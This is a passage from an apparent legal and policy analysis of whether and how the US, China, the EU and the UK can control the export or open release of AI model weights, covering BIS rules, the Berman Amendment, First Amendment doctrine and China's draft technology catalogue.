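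Existing open models would need an exemption too, or thousands of people who had lawfully reposted them would suddenly be hosting controlled items.

The exception could also be much milder. BIS could require developers to send it a link and test results a month before release, and leave the weights outside the EAR once they had done so. That would resemble the encryption rule after 2000, except that officials would get the notice early enough to react. BIS would need some further power to stop a release.

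BIS should be cautious because published weights, unlike the material in the encryption and gun precedents, have never been controlled. In both precedents, Commerce was taking over material that the State Department already controlled, and the exception kept that control from lapsing. Paragraph (d) would be the first exception to take away a freedom that publishers already had, and companies have built products on the assumption that this freedom will continue.

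### Could BIS add the exception without public comment?

The US could probably control published weights. In the U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024), Congress exempted BIS's work under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) from notice and comment and from ordinary court review. Two congressional committees would get advance notice, but they have no veto. The law that ECRA replaced had a similar exemption, but in the U.S. Code's *§ 4615. Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress said it intended the agency, where practicable, to propose new controls and take comments before imposing them. Section 4821 has no such statement.

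The gun litigation suggests that a court could refuse to hear a challenge to controls on weights. The states had a serious complaint about BIS's rule, but they lost because the Ninth Circuit would not hear it. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that BIS had gone beyond what ECRA allows.

Commerce would face more requirements if it acted under section 4817, the provision on emerging and foundational technologies that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic. In FindLaw's text of the section, the government identifies these technologies through an interagency process that must "include a notice and comment period". The exemption in section 4821 does not remove this requirement, because the requirement comes from ECRA itself, not from general administrative law. Officials must also consider how far the technology has developed abroad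 and whether a control would be effective in limiting its spread. Both factors make a control on open weights harder to justify when Chinese companies publish strong models of their own. The State Department must then propose the control to other countries through the multilateral export-control groups. BIS would therefore have good reason to rely on its general authority instead.

### Could a letter stop a release before it happens?

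Commerce can issue an is-informed letter faster than a regulation, and weights that a developer is about to publish are still subject to the EAR. Section 4817 expressly lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a license. But those controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires notice and comment. The natural reading is that the technology must be identified before interim controls can apply to it. Commerce could respond that interim controls would be of little use if they had to wait for the whole process. No court has decided the question.

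BIS could avoid it by citing one of its end-use rules instead, as Lutnick also did. But a letter cannot change the definition of "export", so it could stop a public release only if publishing already counts as an export. The encryption rules are good evidence that the ordinary definition does not cover publishing, because Commerce thought it needed a special one to treat posting encryption software online as an export.

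Even so, a letter might work in practice. A developer that published anyway would be openly defying the department that could refer it for prosecution, and relying on an argument no court had accepted. Anthropic had a respectable argument that hosted access to Fable 5 was not an export, and it still switched the model off within ninety minutes. A company planning an open release might be even more likely to comply, because it would have no customers using the model yet and so would lose less by waiting.

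### The Berman Amendment

Congress has limited the president's emergency powers over information since 1988. The Berman Amendment is part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. It stops the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit trade in "information or informational materials". Congress broadened the amendment in 1994 to cover any format or medium, and the examples it lists include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs. In 2020 federal judges relied on it to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

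The text of ECRA suggests that the Berman Amendment also limits the EAR, although the Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use that section to control any technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. A broader provision, 50 U.S.C. 4813(b), bars the use of ECRA's authority to control items that section 1702(b) protects, with an exception concerning donations such as food and medicine. Lutnick's reliance on ECRA therefore did not rule out the claim by Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech that Fable 5 was informational material.

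It is uncertain whether weights qualify for the exemption. A file of numbers on a public website somewhat resembles a dataset on a CD-ROM. The Treasury Department has long read the exemption to cover only works that already exist. Released weights fit that condition better than a chatbot's future answers do, because they are finished before anyone downloads them. The government would reply that people use weights to run a machine, not to inform themselves.

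A stronger argument for the government is that published weights, even if the Berman Amendment protects them today, would lose that protection once BIS made them subject to the EAR for national security reasons. The amendment does not protect exports "otherwise controlled" under certain provisions of the Export Administration Act of 1979, including its national security controls. Treasury's Iran sanctions likewise exclude software subject to the EAR from the exemption.

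However, Congress repealed those provisions in 2018, so a developer could argue that the reference to them no longer applies. The government would argue that the reference carries over to controls under ECRA. If it carried over to every national security control, BIS could remove the protection from any informational material by controlling it, and the limit Congress put into ECRA would have very little effect. That is a good reason to doubt the government's broadest reading, but it does not show that weights are informational materials.

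### Bills in Congress

In May 2024 a bipartisan group in the House tried to give Commerce clearer authority by introducing the ENFORCE Act (Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports). The bill would have amended ECRA to let Commerce control AI systems that threaten national security and restrict the help Americans give foreigners with them. Its interim definition covered systems that someone could foreseeably modify to help make weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks, even if the developer had added safeguards. That wording fits open models, whose safeguards users can remove. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but the full House never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

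The act would mainly have weakened the argument that Congress never meant ECRA to cover AI models. It would not itself have required a license for open weights. BIS would still have had to write the control and deal with section 734.7.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, proposed in January 2025, would ban exports of AI technology to China and many kinds of joint research. Read literally, it could apply to an American who posts weights that people in China can download. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before deployment. That bill would regulate releases directly, so the government would not have to argue that publishing is an export. Both bills went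 to Senate committees and will lapse in early January 2027 unless enacted first. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, concerns access to items within ECRA's jurisdiction and would not change the exclusion for published material.

### Did the earlier controls slow the spread?

The encryption control did little to keep code inside the United States. Karn says the code on his disk had been on foreign websites for years while the government was still refusing to let him export it. He was a party to the dispute, but other evidence supports his account. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned books containing the source code of PGP, a popular American encryption program, and rebuilt it without breaking American law. Two years later Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed encryption products and counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States.

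Export controls on encryption could slow companies that wanted to sell a product lawfully, but anyone who only wanted the code could get it. The controls had more effect on what ordinary people used. American companies sold strong encryption at home and weak versions abroad, so for several years foreign users of the leading web browsers usually got keys that a determined student could break in about a week. In 2015, long after the policy ended, researchers found that many web servers would still accept export-grade keys, which left Americans open to attack as well.

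The State Department acted too late to stop the gun files from spreading. People downloaded the Liberator about 100,000 times in the two days or so before Defense Distributed removed it, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. The later court orders kept the files off the group's public site but did not remove those copies. Designers abroad also produced better guns. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that a designer in Germany released in 2020, needs no commercially made gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have used it.

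These facts don't prove that the control on gun files failed. Downloading the files is not the same as printing a gun, and some people who would have printed one from a well-run public website may have given up when they had to search for the files, though no one has measured how many. For both technologies, the clearest evidence is that a control imposed after publication did not recover the files. Neither case is strong evidence about a license requirement that stops the first copy of a model from getting out, because the encryption code and the Liberator files were already public when the government tried to restrict them.

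## Does the First Amendment protect the release of weights?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the release of model weights. Nobody has needed an answer yet, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves published weights outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Harvard Law Review says this exclusion broadly codifies First Amendment values. If BIS removed the exclusion, developers would have few grounds besides the First Amendment to challenge the change, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars most lawsuits over BIS's rules.

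A court would have to decide whether weights are speech, then how strong a reason the government needs to restrict them, and then whether requiring permission in advance makes the restriction harder to justify. The answers depend partly on what BIS does, so suppose it adopts one of two rules. Under the license rule, nobody may release weights trained with 10²⁶ or more operations without a license. Under the ban, BIS forbids the release of one model because government testers found that it would substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

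### Rulings on neighboring questions

The closest rulings concern what models write. In 2025 the first court to face that question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. The case then settled, according to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

Elon Musk's company xAI has lost early rulings in two free-speech cases. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, although he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. LawAI reports that the case is on appeal at the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that in September another judge declined to block Minnesota's ban on technology for making fake nude images, finding that the balance of equities weighed heavily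 in the state's favor. He also held it against xAI that the company took almost three months to sue, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes. A developer that spent months negotiating with the Commerce Department over an export order might face the same objection if it then asked for an injunction.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon matters more for export licensing, even though it doesn't involve weights. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. Fortune (2026) reported that she had called the government's position "really troubling" at a July hearing, and that a narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington. A retaliation claim doesn't depend on whether weights are speech, so if BIS refused a developer a license because of its executives' public statements, the refusal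 would be unlawful even if the First Amendment didn't protect the weights themselves.

### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment generally does not protect the release of weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, which is why the appeals courts in the encryption cases treated it as expressive. Weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by reading them. He borrows an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, almost any object would be speech, because almost all objects convey information about themselves.

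Rozenshtein made a similar case with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defends a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They rely on the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that a person intend to convey a "particularized message" and that viewers be likely to understand it. A developer that posts 140 gigabytes of numbers usually meets neither condition. Someone who posts them to protest AI regulation might meet both. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would then apply, but he thinks the government could still win.

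Like model weights, the raw output of a seismograph is unreadable, but a court might well protect its publication as scientific data. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run a model, not as a description of the world.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view, at least for models trained on language. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. The weights encode a representation of an enormous body of human speech, which people made many judgments in selecting. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the curation of a model differently. He doesn't consider it a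 problem that people can't read raw weights, since the same is true of the etched surface of a CD-ROM.

The CD-ROM comparison is weaker than it looks. A drive turns the marks etched on a disc back into the text or song that someone recorded, but most of the text a model produces was not written by its developer or by anyone whose work is in its training data. Paradis concedes that models abstract their sources far more than a recording does, but doubts that this matters under existing doctrine.

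His argument about curation is better. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, and a government might want to suppress one of them for that reason. But unlike a newspaper's readers, who see what the editor selected, someone who downloads a model's weights sees none of the documents used to train it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Paradis. They expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights, because engineers write, read and teach the algorithms. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and builders even though its elevator shafts and foundations are purely functional.

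Mark and Scher also liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. As Rozenshtein notes, however, the court explicitly disclaimed any holding about object code, so the comparison provides no precedent for or against protecting weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat the release of weights as conduct because people do not use weights to communicate with each other.

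Even if weights are not speech, a rule against releasing them may limit what people can write or read. Rozenshtein observes that the object code of a video game is not itself protected, but that the government still could not ban the game's sale. The case for protecting weights therefore depends partly on how much protection a model's answers deserve.

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that no one with First Amendment rights communicates through a model's outputs. He reasons that the model has no rights, its developer never thought of most of the answers, and users ask because they want something they have not already thought of. He would still give outputs some protection, though less than protected speech receives, either as tools for making speech, like loudspeakers, or as material that people have an interest in hearing.

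Barthold (2026) argues for full protection in *AI + 1A*, on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and that developers exercise editorial control when they train a model. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) take the most strongly opposed position in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that outputs are not speech because models have no intentions, and that users therefore have little or no right to receive them.

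Salib's middle position seems the most persuasive. A law that banned chatbots from criticizing the government would threaten free speech even if no human had written the criticism, and the joint Lawfare article agrees that courts would strike it down. But this reasoning protects weights only indirectly. Rozenshtein points out that most users don't need the weights, because they use closed models or reach a model through the cloud. A rule against releasing weights would most affect people who have to run a model on their own machines, such as a journalist who doesn't want a company to see her drafts.

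### How good a reason does the government need?

If a court found nothing expressive about releasing weights, the government would need only a rational basis for restricting their release, and both hypothetical rules would easily pass. Otherwise, the court would probably apply one of two tests.

Strict scrutiny is the harder test for the government to meet. The government must show that it has a compelling interest, such as preventing mass deaths, and that the rule is narrowly tailored to that interest. A narrowly tailored rule restricts little speech that doesn't cause the harm, leaves out little speech that does, and could not be replaced by a less restrictive rule that worked as well.

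The other test comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. It applies to conduct that is partly expressive. A court works through these steps:

1. Does the government have the constitutional power to regulate the activity?
2. Does the rule further an important or substantial interest?
3. Is that interest unrelated to suppressing free expression?
4. Is the incidental restriction on expression no greater than the interest requires?

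Courts apply the last step fairly loosely, and the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option. But Atkinson and colleagues explain that under this kind of intermediate scrutiny, the government may have to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will actually reduce it.

The level of scrutiny depends largely on whether the government is regulating speech because of its content. Paradis moves too quickly from the claim that weights are speech to the conclusion that strict scrutiny applies. Even for ordinary speech, a rule that applies regardless of what people say, such as a limit on concert volume, gets only intermediate scrutiny. A compute threshold applies regardless of what a model outputs, so the license rule might avoid strict scrutiny even if weights are speech. Paradis compares rules on a model's size to rules on an image's resolution,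 which he thinks would face strict scrutiny, but a court could easily treat both as content-neutral.

The license rule would probably survive *O'Brien* if BIS granted most applications quickly. Preventing mass-casualty attacks is an important interest, and a developer waiting for its license could still publish a paper, release its source code or offer the model as a hosted service. The government's case would be weaker if BIS presumed denial, because many models above the threshold are probably harmless. It would also be weaker if equally capable foreign models were already free to download.

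The license rule would probably fail strict scrutiny. A developer that left dangerous biology out of its training data would need a license for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, while someone who trained a much smaller model on pathogen research would not. BIS could test models for dangerous abilities instead of relying on compute.

The ban is much better tailored, but it is more likely to face strict scrutiny because BIS would be forbidding the model's release over what it can tell people. Encryption software scrambles messages whether or not anyone reads the code, whereas a model that explains how to grow a pathogen contributes to a weapon only if a person reads the explanation and acts on it. The government could more easily argue that the ban regulates function if the model could break into power stations by itself.

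The joint Lawfare article argues that even a limit tied to biological weapons regulates weights for what they do rather than what they express. Mark and Scher are less confident. They think that instructions for a bioweapon would still be speech, and that a court might treat text-based safety tests as regulating content.

The ban would have a fair chance of surviving even strict scrutiny. The outcome would probably depend on whether the model gave help that people couldn't get elsewhere. If a free Chinese model gave the same instructions, banning this one would achieve little. The developer could also propose releasing a version trained without the dangerous material, and the government would have to explain why that wasn't good enough.

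Paradis accepts that some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny, and that existing doctrine would support laws against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs. He and his opponents disagree much more about the license rule than about a ban backed by good evidence.

### Is a license requirement a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional but allow some licensing systems with strict procedural safeguards. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring cinemas to submit films to a state censorship board.

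BIS's ordinary licensing would fail each of the *Freedman* requirements:

| *Freedman* requirement | BIS licensing now | What a license for weights would need |
|---|---|---|
| A short, fixed deadline | Congress urged decisions within 30 days but did not require them | A binding deadline, after which the developer may publish |
| The burden is on the government | The exporter must apply, and BIS may presume denial | BIS must justify any refusal, and go to court if the developer contests it |
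| Prompt court review | ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary review | A quick ruling by a judge on whether the refusal was justified |

Mark and Scher add that officials need clear standards for granting or refusing a license. They conclude that a licensing system for model releases could be constitutional if it had these safeguards. BIS could write standards and deadlines into its own regulations, but it would probably need Congress to provide full court review.

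The government could argue that the license rule doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for permits to hold large gatherings in a park, because the city's rule applied regardless of what people wanted to say there. But the Court still required standards clear enough for a judge to check the official's decision. The license rule is neutral about who must apply, since that depends only on compute, but BIS's decisions would not be neutral if it based them on what the model can write. And if BIS could refuse a license whenever a release seemed contrary to foreign policy, it would have the kind of open-ended discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

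The doctrine covers only licensing that is closely enough connected to expression, so it would not apply to licensing weights if Rozenshtein is right that releasing them is generally not expressive. Vagle avoids this dispute by arguing that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech.

That is good advice even if the government expects to win the argument about weights. If officials wrote the safeguards in at the start, a court could uphold the licensing system without deciding a difficult constitutional question. The safeguards would also make it harder for officials to refuse a license because of a model's political slant or its developer's public statements. Judge Lin's ruling against the government is a reason to take the risk of such refusals seriously.

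Testing a powerful model takes time, however, and if officials missed the deadline, the developer could release weights that nobody can recall. The June 2026 executive order already lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, so a deadline of about that length may be workable. A judge could extend it in an individual case if the government showed that it had found something dangerous and needed more time to check.

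If weights are speech, the *Freedman* safeguards would not be enough to make the ban constitutional, because the ban forbids a particular publication outright. The government sought the same kind of ban in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication could be stopped only if it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage."

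The damage from releasing a dangerous model would be irreparable, but it might not be direct or immediate, because someone would still have to decide to build a weapon and succeed. Mark and Scher describe a 1979 case in which a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the order.

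Congress could avoid this problem by making it a crime to release any model that meets a published definition of dangerous capability. Such a law would not be a prior restraint, because no official or judge would forbid a particular release in advance. It could still face strict scrutiny. Developers would also have to judge for themselves whether the law covered their models, and it might not deter someone who was willing to go to prison or who lived abroad.

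### How much would national security change?

Courts usually defer to the executive branch on foreign threats, and the most helpful precedent for the government is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organizations how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court accepted that the law against supporting such organizations restricted the group's speech, but it upheld the law, partly because any help could free up resources for violence. The government did not have to show that either organization was about to attack the United States.

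Mark and Scher think that releasing a dangerous model raises the same concern, since it would give hostile groups resources they lacked. The comparison is limited because the law in *Holder* covered help that people gave in coordination with a terrorist organization or under its direction, and left them free to speak independently in its favor. A developer that posts weights publicly is not coordinating with such an organization.

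Deference would help the government most where the evidence consists of predictions, such as how much a model would speed up work on a weapon. It might also keep the developer from arguing that foreigners can get equivalent models elsewhere, as it kept Phil Karn from doing when he challenged the control on his encryption disk. It would help much less in defending the procedure for deciding licenses. Even if officials know more than judges about pathogens, that doesn't justify giving them unlimited time to decide or preventing courts from reviewing their reasons. Deference would therefore help the government defend the ban more than the license rule, whose main weaknesses are procedural.

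The government would also stress that export controls concern foreigners, who generally have no First Amendment rights abroad. But a rule against posting weights publicly also keeps Americans from getting the weights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda through the mail. BIS could weaken this objection by allowing downloads from sites that verified each user's residence, though many Americans would dislike having to identify themselves to get the file.

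### What about people who do read weights?

Interpretability researchers study weights to find out how a model works. They use software to look for patterns in the numbers, much as astronomers use software to interpret telescope readings. According to the joint Lawfare article, leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. The claim that nobody can read weights will weaken as interpretability methods improve.

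Rozenshtein's argument about what people mainly use weights for would hold even if researchers could read weights. Similarly, biologists can read a virus's genome, but that doesn't make mailing a live sample speech.

Researchers would do better to claim protection for their own publications than for weights in general. Suppose a university group finds the part of a model that makes it give deceptive answers, and wants to post the weights with its paper so that others can check the finding. Because the weights are evidence for a scientific claim, a court could rule that BIS may not apply the license rule to the group's release, while leaving the rule in force for companies. The group's case would be especially strong if the model were old and weak, because controlling it would do nothing for national security.

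The same claim would do little against the ban, because a model that helps people make biological weapons is equally dangerous whether a company or a university posts it. The government could also let researchers examine the weights on a secure computer, though scientists who couldn't get access would have to trust the results. BIS could make the license rule easier to defend under any of these tests by exempting weak models released for research and letting vetted researchers share the stronger ones among themselves.

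## How do China, the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the export of models?

China proposed an export control on the weights of frontier models on October 16, 2026. The proposal uses the same compute threshold as the US diffusion rule, 10²⁶ operations, but would treat the open release of a large model as an export that needs a license. The European Union and the United Kingdom do not appear to include model weights on their control lists. Both exclude published technology from their controls, much as the United States does, though a Dutch court once held that a scientist needed an export license to publish a paper.

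### China's three tests

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) issued Announcement No. 48 with the science ministry, proposing to add 40 technologies to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a license to export restricted ones.

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model, which covers its weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training know-how, if the model meets any one of three tests:

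1. its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
2. it has at least 2 trillion parameters
3. its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

The parameter test covers models that the American compute threshold would have missed. A mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active on each token, takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 40 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the American threshold. China would still restrict the model. According to Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the global top ten, so it would meet the third test.

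*What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, praises the thresholds for sparing companies from guessing what regulators want. The first two do, but the top-ten ranking is harder to plan around because leaderboards disagree and a model's rank changes whenever a competitor releases something better. A developer can keep a model to 1.9 trillion parameters but can't reliably keep it out of the top ten without making it worse.

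Other entries in the draft depend on the data used to train a model or on what the technology is used for. China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data", the most sensitive category in its data security law, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the next category down. According to Yuyuan Tantian, these rules would apply to models of any size. The draft would also ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with it.

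FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report of July 7, before the proposal, that Beijing was considering controls on models. The report came a few weeks after the US order against Anthropic. The ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

### What already applies

The restrictions are only a draft. The public had until November 15 to comment, and companies will not need licenses under the new entries until the ministries put the revised catalogue into force. But the announcement also created a registration duty that took effect immediately. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the export with the commerce ministry, even if the export had already begun. The ministry requires registration in these cases:

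- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands
- any other case that the ministry specifies by notice

Exporters must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. The announcement sets no standard that a registration must meet, so the requirement serves more to collect information than to license exports. Read literally, the announcement requires only registration for now, even for technologies that China plans to ban, though officials would presumably intervene if an exporter tried to register one.

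The case about foreign control is probably partly a response to Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent. Rong writes that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by Meta for $2 billion or more. China blocked the sale in April 2026 under its foreign investment rules. Under the new duty, the government would learn of such a deal before it closed.

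### Is an open release an export?

China treats open-sourcing AI technology as an export, at least the first time the technology is released. In CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026), a response to questions about the draft revision, the spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the exports that will qualify for automatic licenses. Companies should be able to export almost as soon as they file. Technology that has already entered the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, is outside the controls.

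A Chinese developer would therefore need a license, however easy to get, to post a restricted model, but nobody would need one to pass on copies. On the better reading of American law, neither step needs a license. Rong expects no real restriction on the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro because their weights are already public. Each successor would need a new license if it met one of the tests.

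The automatic license probably would not help a developer that had trained its model on core data. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the consultations on the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export prohibited technology but can apply for a license to export restricted technology.

Chinese developers have kept releasing models since the announcement. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. An open license permits use abroad, so it seems to fall under the second case above, although the form fits it badly because an open release has no particular recipient and no price. A month later, People's Daily's *Chinese Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open model.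 If that description is correct, the model must be above the 2 trillion mark. The newspaper did not mention registration.

Developers had some influence on the draft. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes reports that the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls. Liu and a colleague said the ministries had adjusted the AI entries since an early version, and that companies now mostly wanted clearer instructions. These reassurances come through an account close to the government, but the releases are good evidence that registration has not stopped open models.

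Even with an automatic license, China could stop an open release simply by withholding the license or withdrawing the special treatment, while BIS would first have to rewrite its regulations. Catherine Thorbecke makes a similar point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that Beijing is still letting models out while making clear that it can stop them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had noted in August that President Xi Jinping called for openness and for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

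### Chatbots in Hangzhou and servers in Singapore

China does not treat access to a model through an app, a website or an API (the interface that programmers use) as an export, even if the model is restricted. The June letter to Anthropic left that question open. The ministry's spokesperson said that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The translator in Toronto could use a chatbot that runs in Hangzhou, and its provider would not need a license.

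If the provider copied the weights to Singapore to serve her faster, that would be an export. The spokesperson said the provider could get an automatic license for lower-risk arrangements, such as hosting the model on its own cloud abroad. The registration duty seems narrower than the draft on this point, since a company that moves weights between its own servers has not obviously sold or licensed anything.

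The ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This is a real concession, because the weights leave China when the model is installed on a device abroad. The reason may be that, according to the spokesperson, the catalogue does not cover products made with controlled technology.

None of the registration cases mentions showing weights to a foreigner inside China, and the spokesperson's test depends on whether the weights cross the border. A French engineer at a laboratory in Beijing could therefore probably work with restricted weights without an export taking place. China's Export Control Law of 2020, which governs separate lists of military, nuclear and dual-use items, is broader because it covers Chinese citizens and companies that provide those items to foreign individuals. If China moved weights onto one of those lists, the engineer's nationality could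 matter.

### The Wassenaar notes

European and British controls both follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries have coordinated their controls on arms and dual-use items since 1996. The members include the United States, the United Kingdom and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. They agree on a common list of items to control, which each member then has to put into its own law.

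Two notes limit what the list covers. Under the General Technology Note, members control technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that put the item on the list. The note also excludes information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note excludes software in the public domain and most software that anyone can buy in a shop and install without much help.

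Wassenaar defines technology or software "in the public domain" as that made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", almost the same words as in the American definition of "published". The Wassenaar definition adds that copyright restrictions do not count. This would help a developer whose license lets anyone download a model but forbids sharing copies, a case the American regulations leave unclear. It would help less if copyright does not protect weights, since the restriction would then rest on contract, which the definition does not mention.

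### The European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, copies both notes into Annex I, its control list. Annex I has no entry for trained models. The closest wording is decades old and covers "neural computers", unusual machines whose hardware can adjust the weights of connections between artificial neurons. It does not cover a file of model weights. An update in November 2025 added quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, among other things, but did not add weights.

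An entry on software for creating and controlling "intrusion software" might cover a model built specially for hacking, but only if a court accepted that weights are software, which the EU defines as programs, or treated them as technology required for a listed item. A general-purpose model would not be covered, even if it were good at finding vulnerabilities.

Unlisted weights still need authorization under Article 4 if a national authority informs the exporter that they may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Such a notice works much like an American is-informed letter. Article 9 also lets a member state control further items for reasons of public security or human rights, and several have used it for quantum and chip technology.

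European law protects a first publication less clearly than American law does. The regulation's definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, which appears to cover an open release. The developer of a listed model would therefore have to rely on the public-domain exclusion, and officials could argue that the exclusion applies only to models already released.

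The Dutch government made that kind of argument in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before publishing a paper in the American journal *Science* on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible through the air between ferrets. He got the license under protest, and his employer challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court upheld it in 2013, rejecting both the public-domain and the basic-research exclusions. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without settling the question. If the first court was right, adding model weights to the EU list would create a system similar to China's, in which the first release needs permission but later copies do not.

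Hosted access is probably not an export of the model, because the user doesn't receive software or technology that would let her run it. But "making available" is a looser phrase than the American "release", and national authorities apply the regulation, so the answer could vary by country.

The EU has no general deemed-export rule. Letting a Chinese engineer in Paris copy model weights is not an export, because the weights have not left the EU. The regulation does restrict technical assistance to visitors who live outside the EU, but only for listed items that may serve the uses in Article 4. This restriction depends on the visitor's residence, not citizenship.

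The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Developers of such models must secure them against theft, among other duties. The Act applies to models placed on the European market and does not require a license to export one.

### The United Kingdom

After Brexit, Great Britain kept its own version of an earlier EU dual-use regulation, including the Wassenaar notes, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The British lists have no evident entry for model weights either. The government can require a license for unlisted items because of their end use, and its military end-use control has covered China since 2022.

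British law protects publication in a way that neither the American statute nor the EU regulation spells out. Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 stops ministers from making an order that restricts scientists' ordinary communications, or making information generally available to the public, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it must. But the minister decides what is necessary, and the government could argue that weights are not "information" within the meaning of the section.

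UK ministers can also act outside export law. In July 2022 they used the National Security and Investment Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could presumably use the Act to stop a company from licensing its closed weights abroad.

Using a hosted British model from abroad is probably not an export of the model, for the same reason as in the EU. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the UK requires a license only in narrow cases, mainly when the person sharing it knows, or the government has told them, that it is for weapons of mass destruction abroad. The UK instead vets many foreign researchers before they arrive, through a clearance scheme for sensitive subjects.

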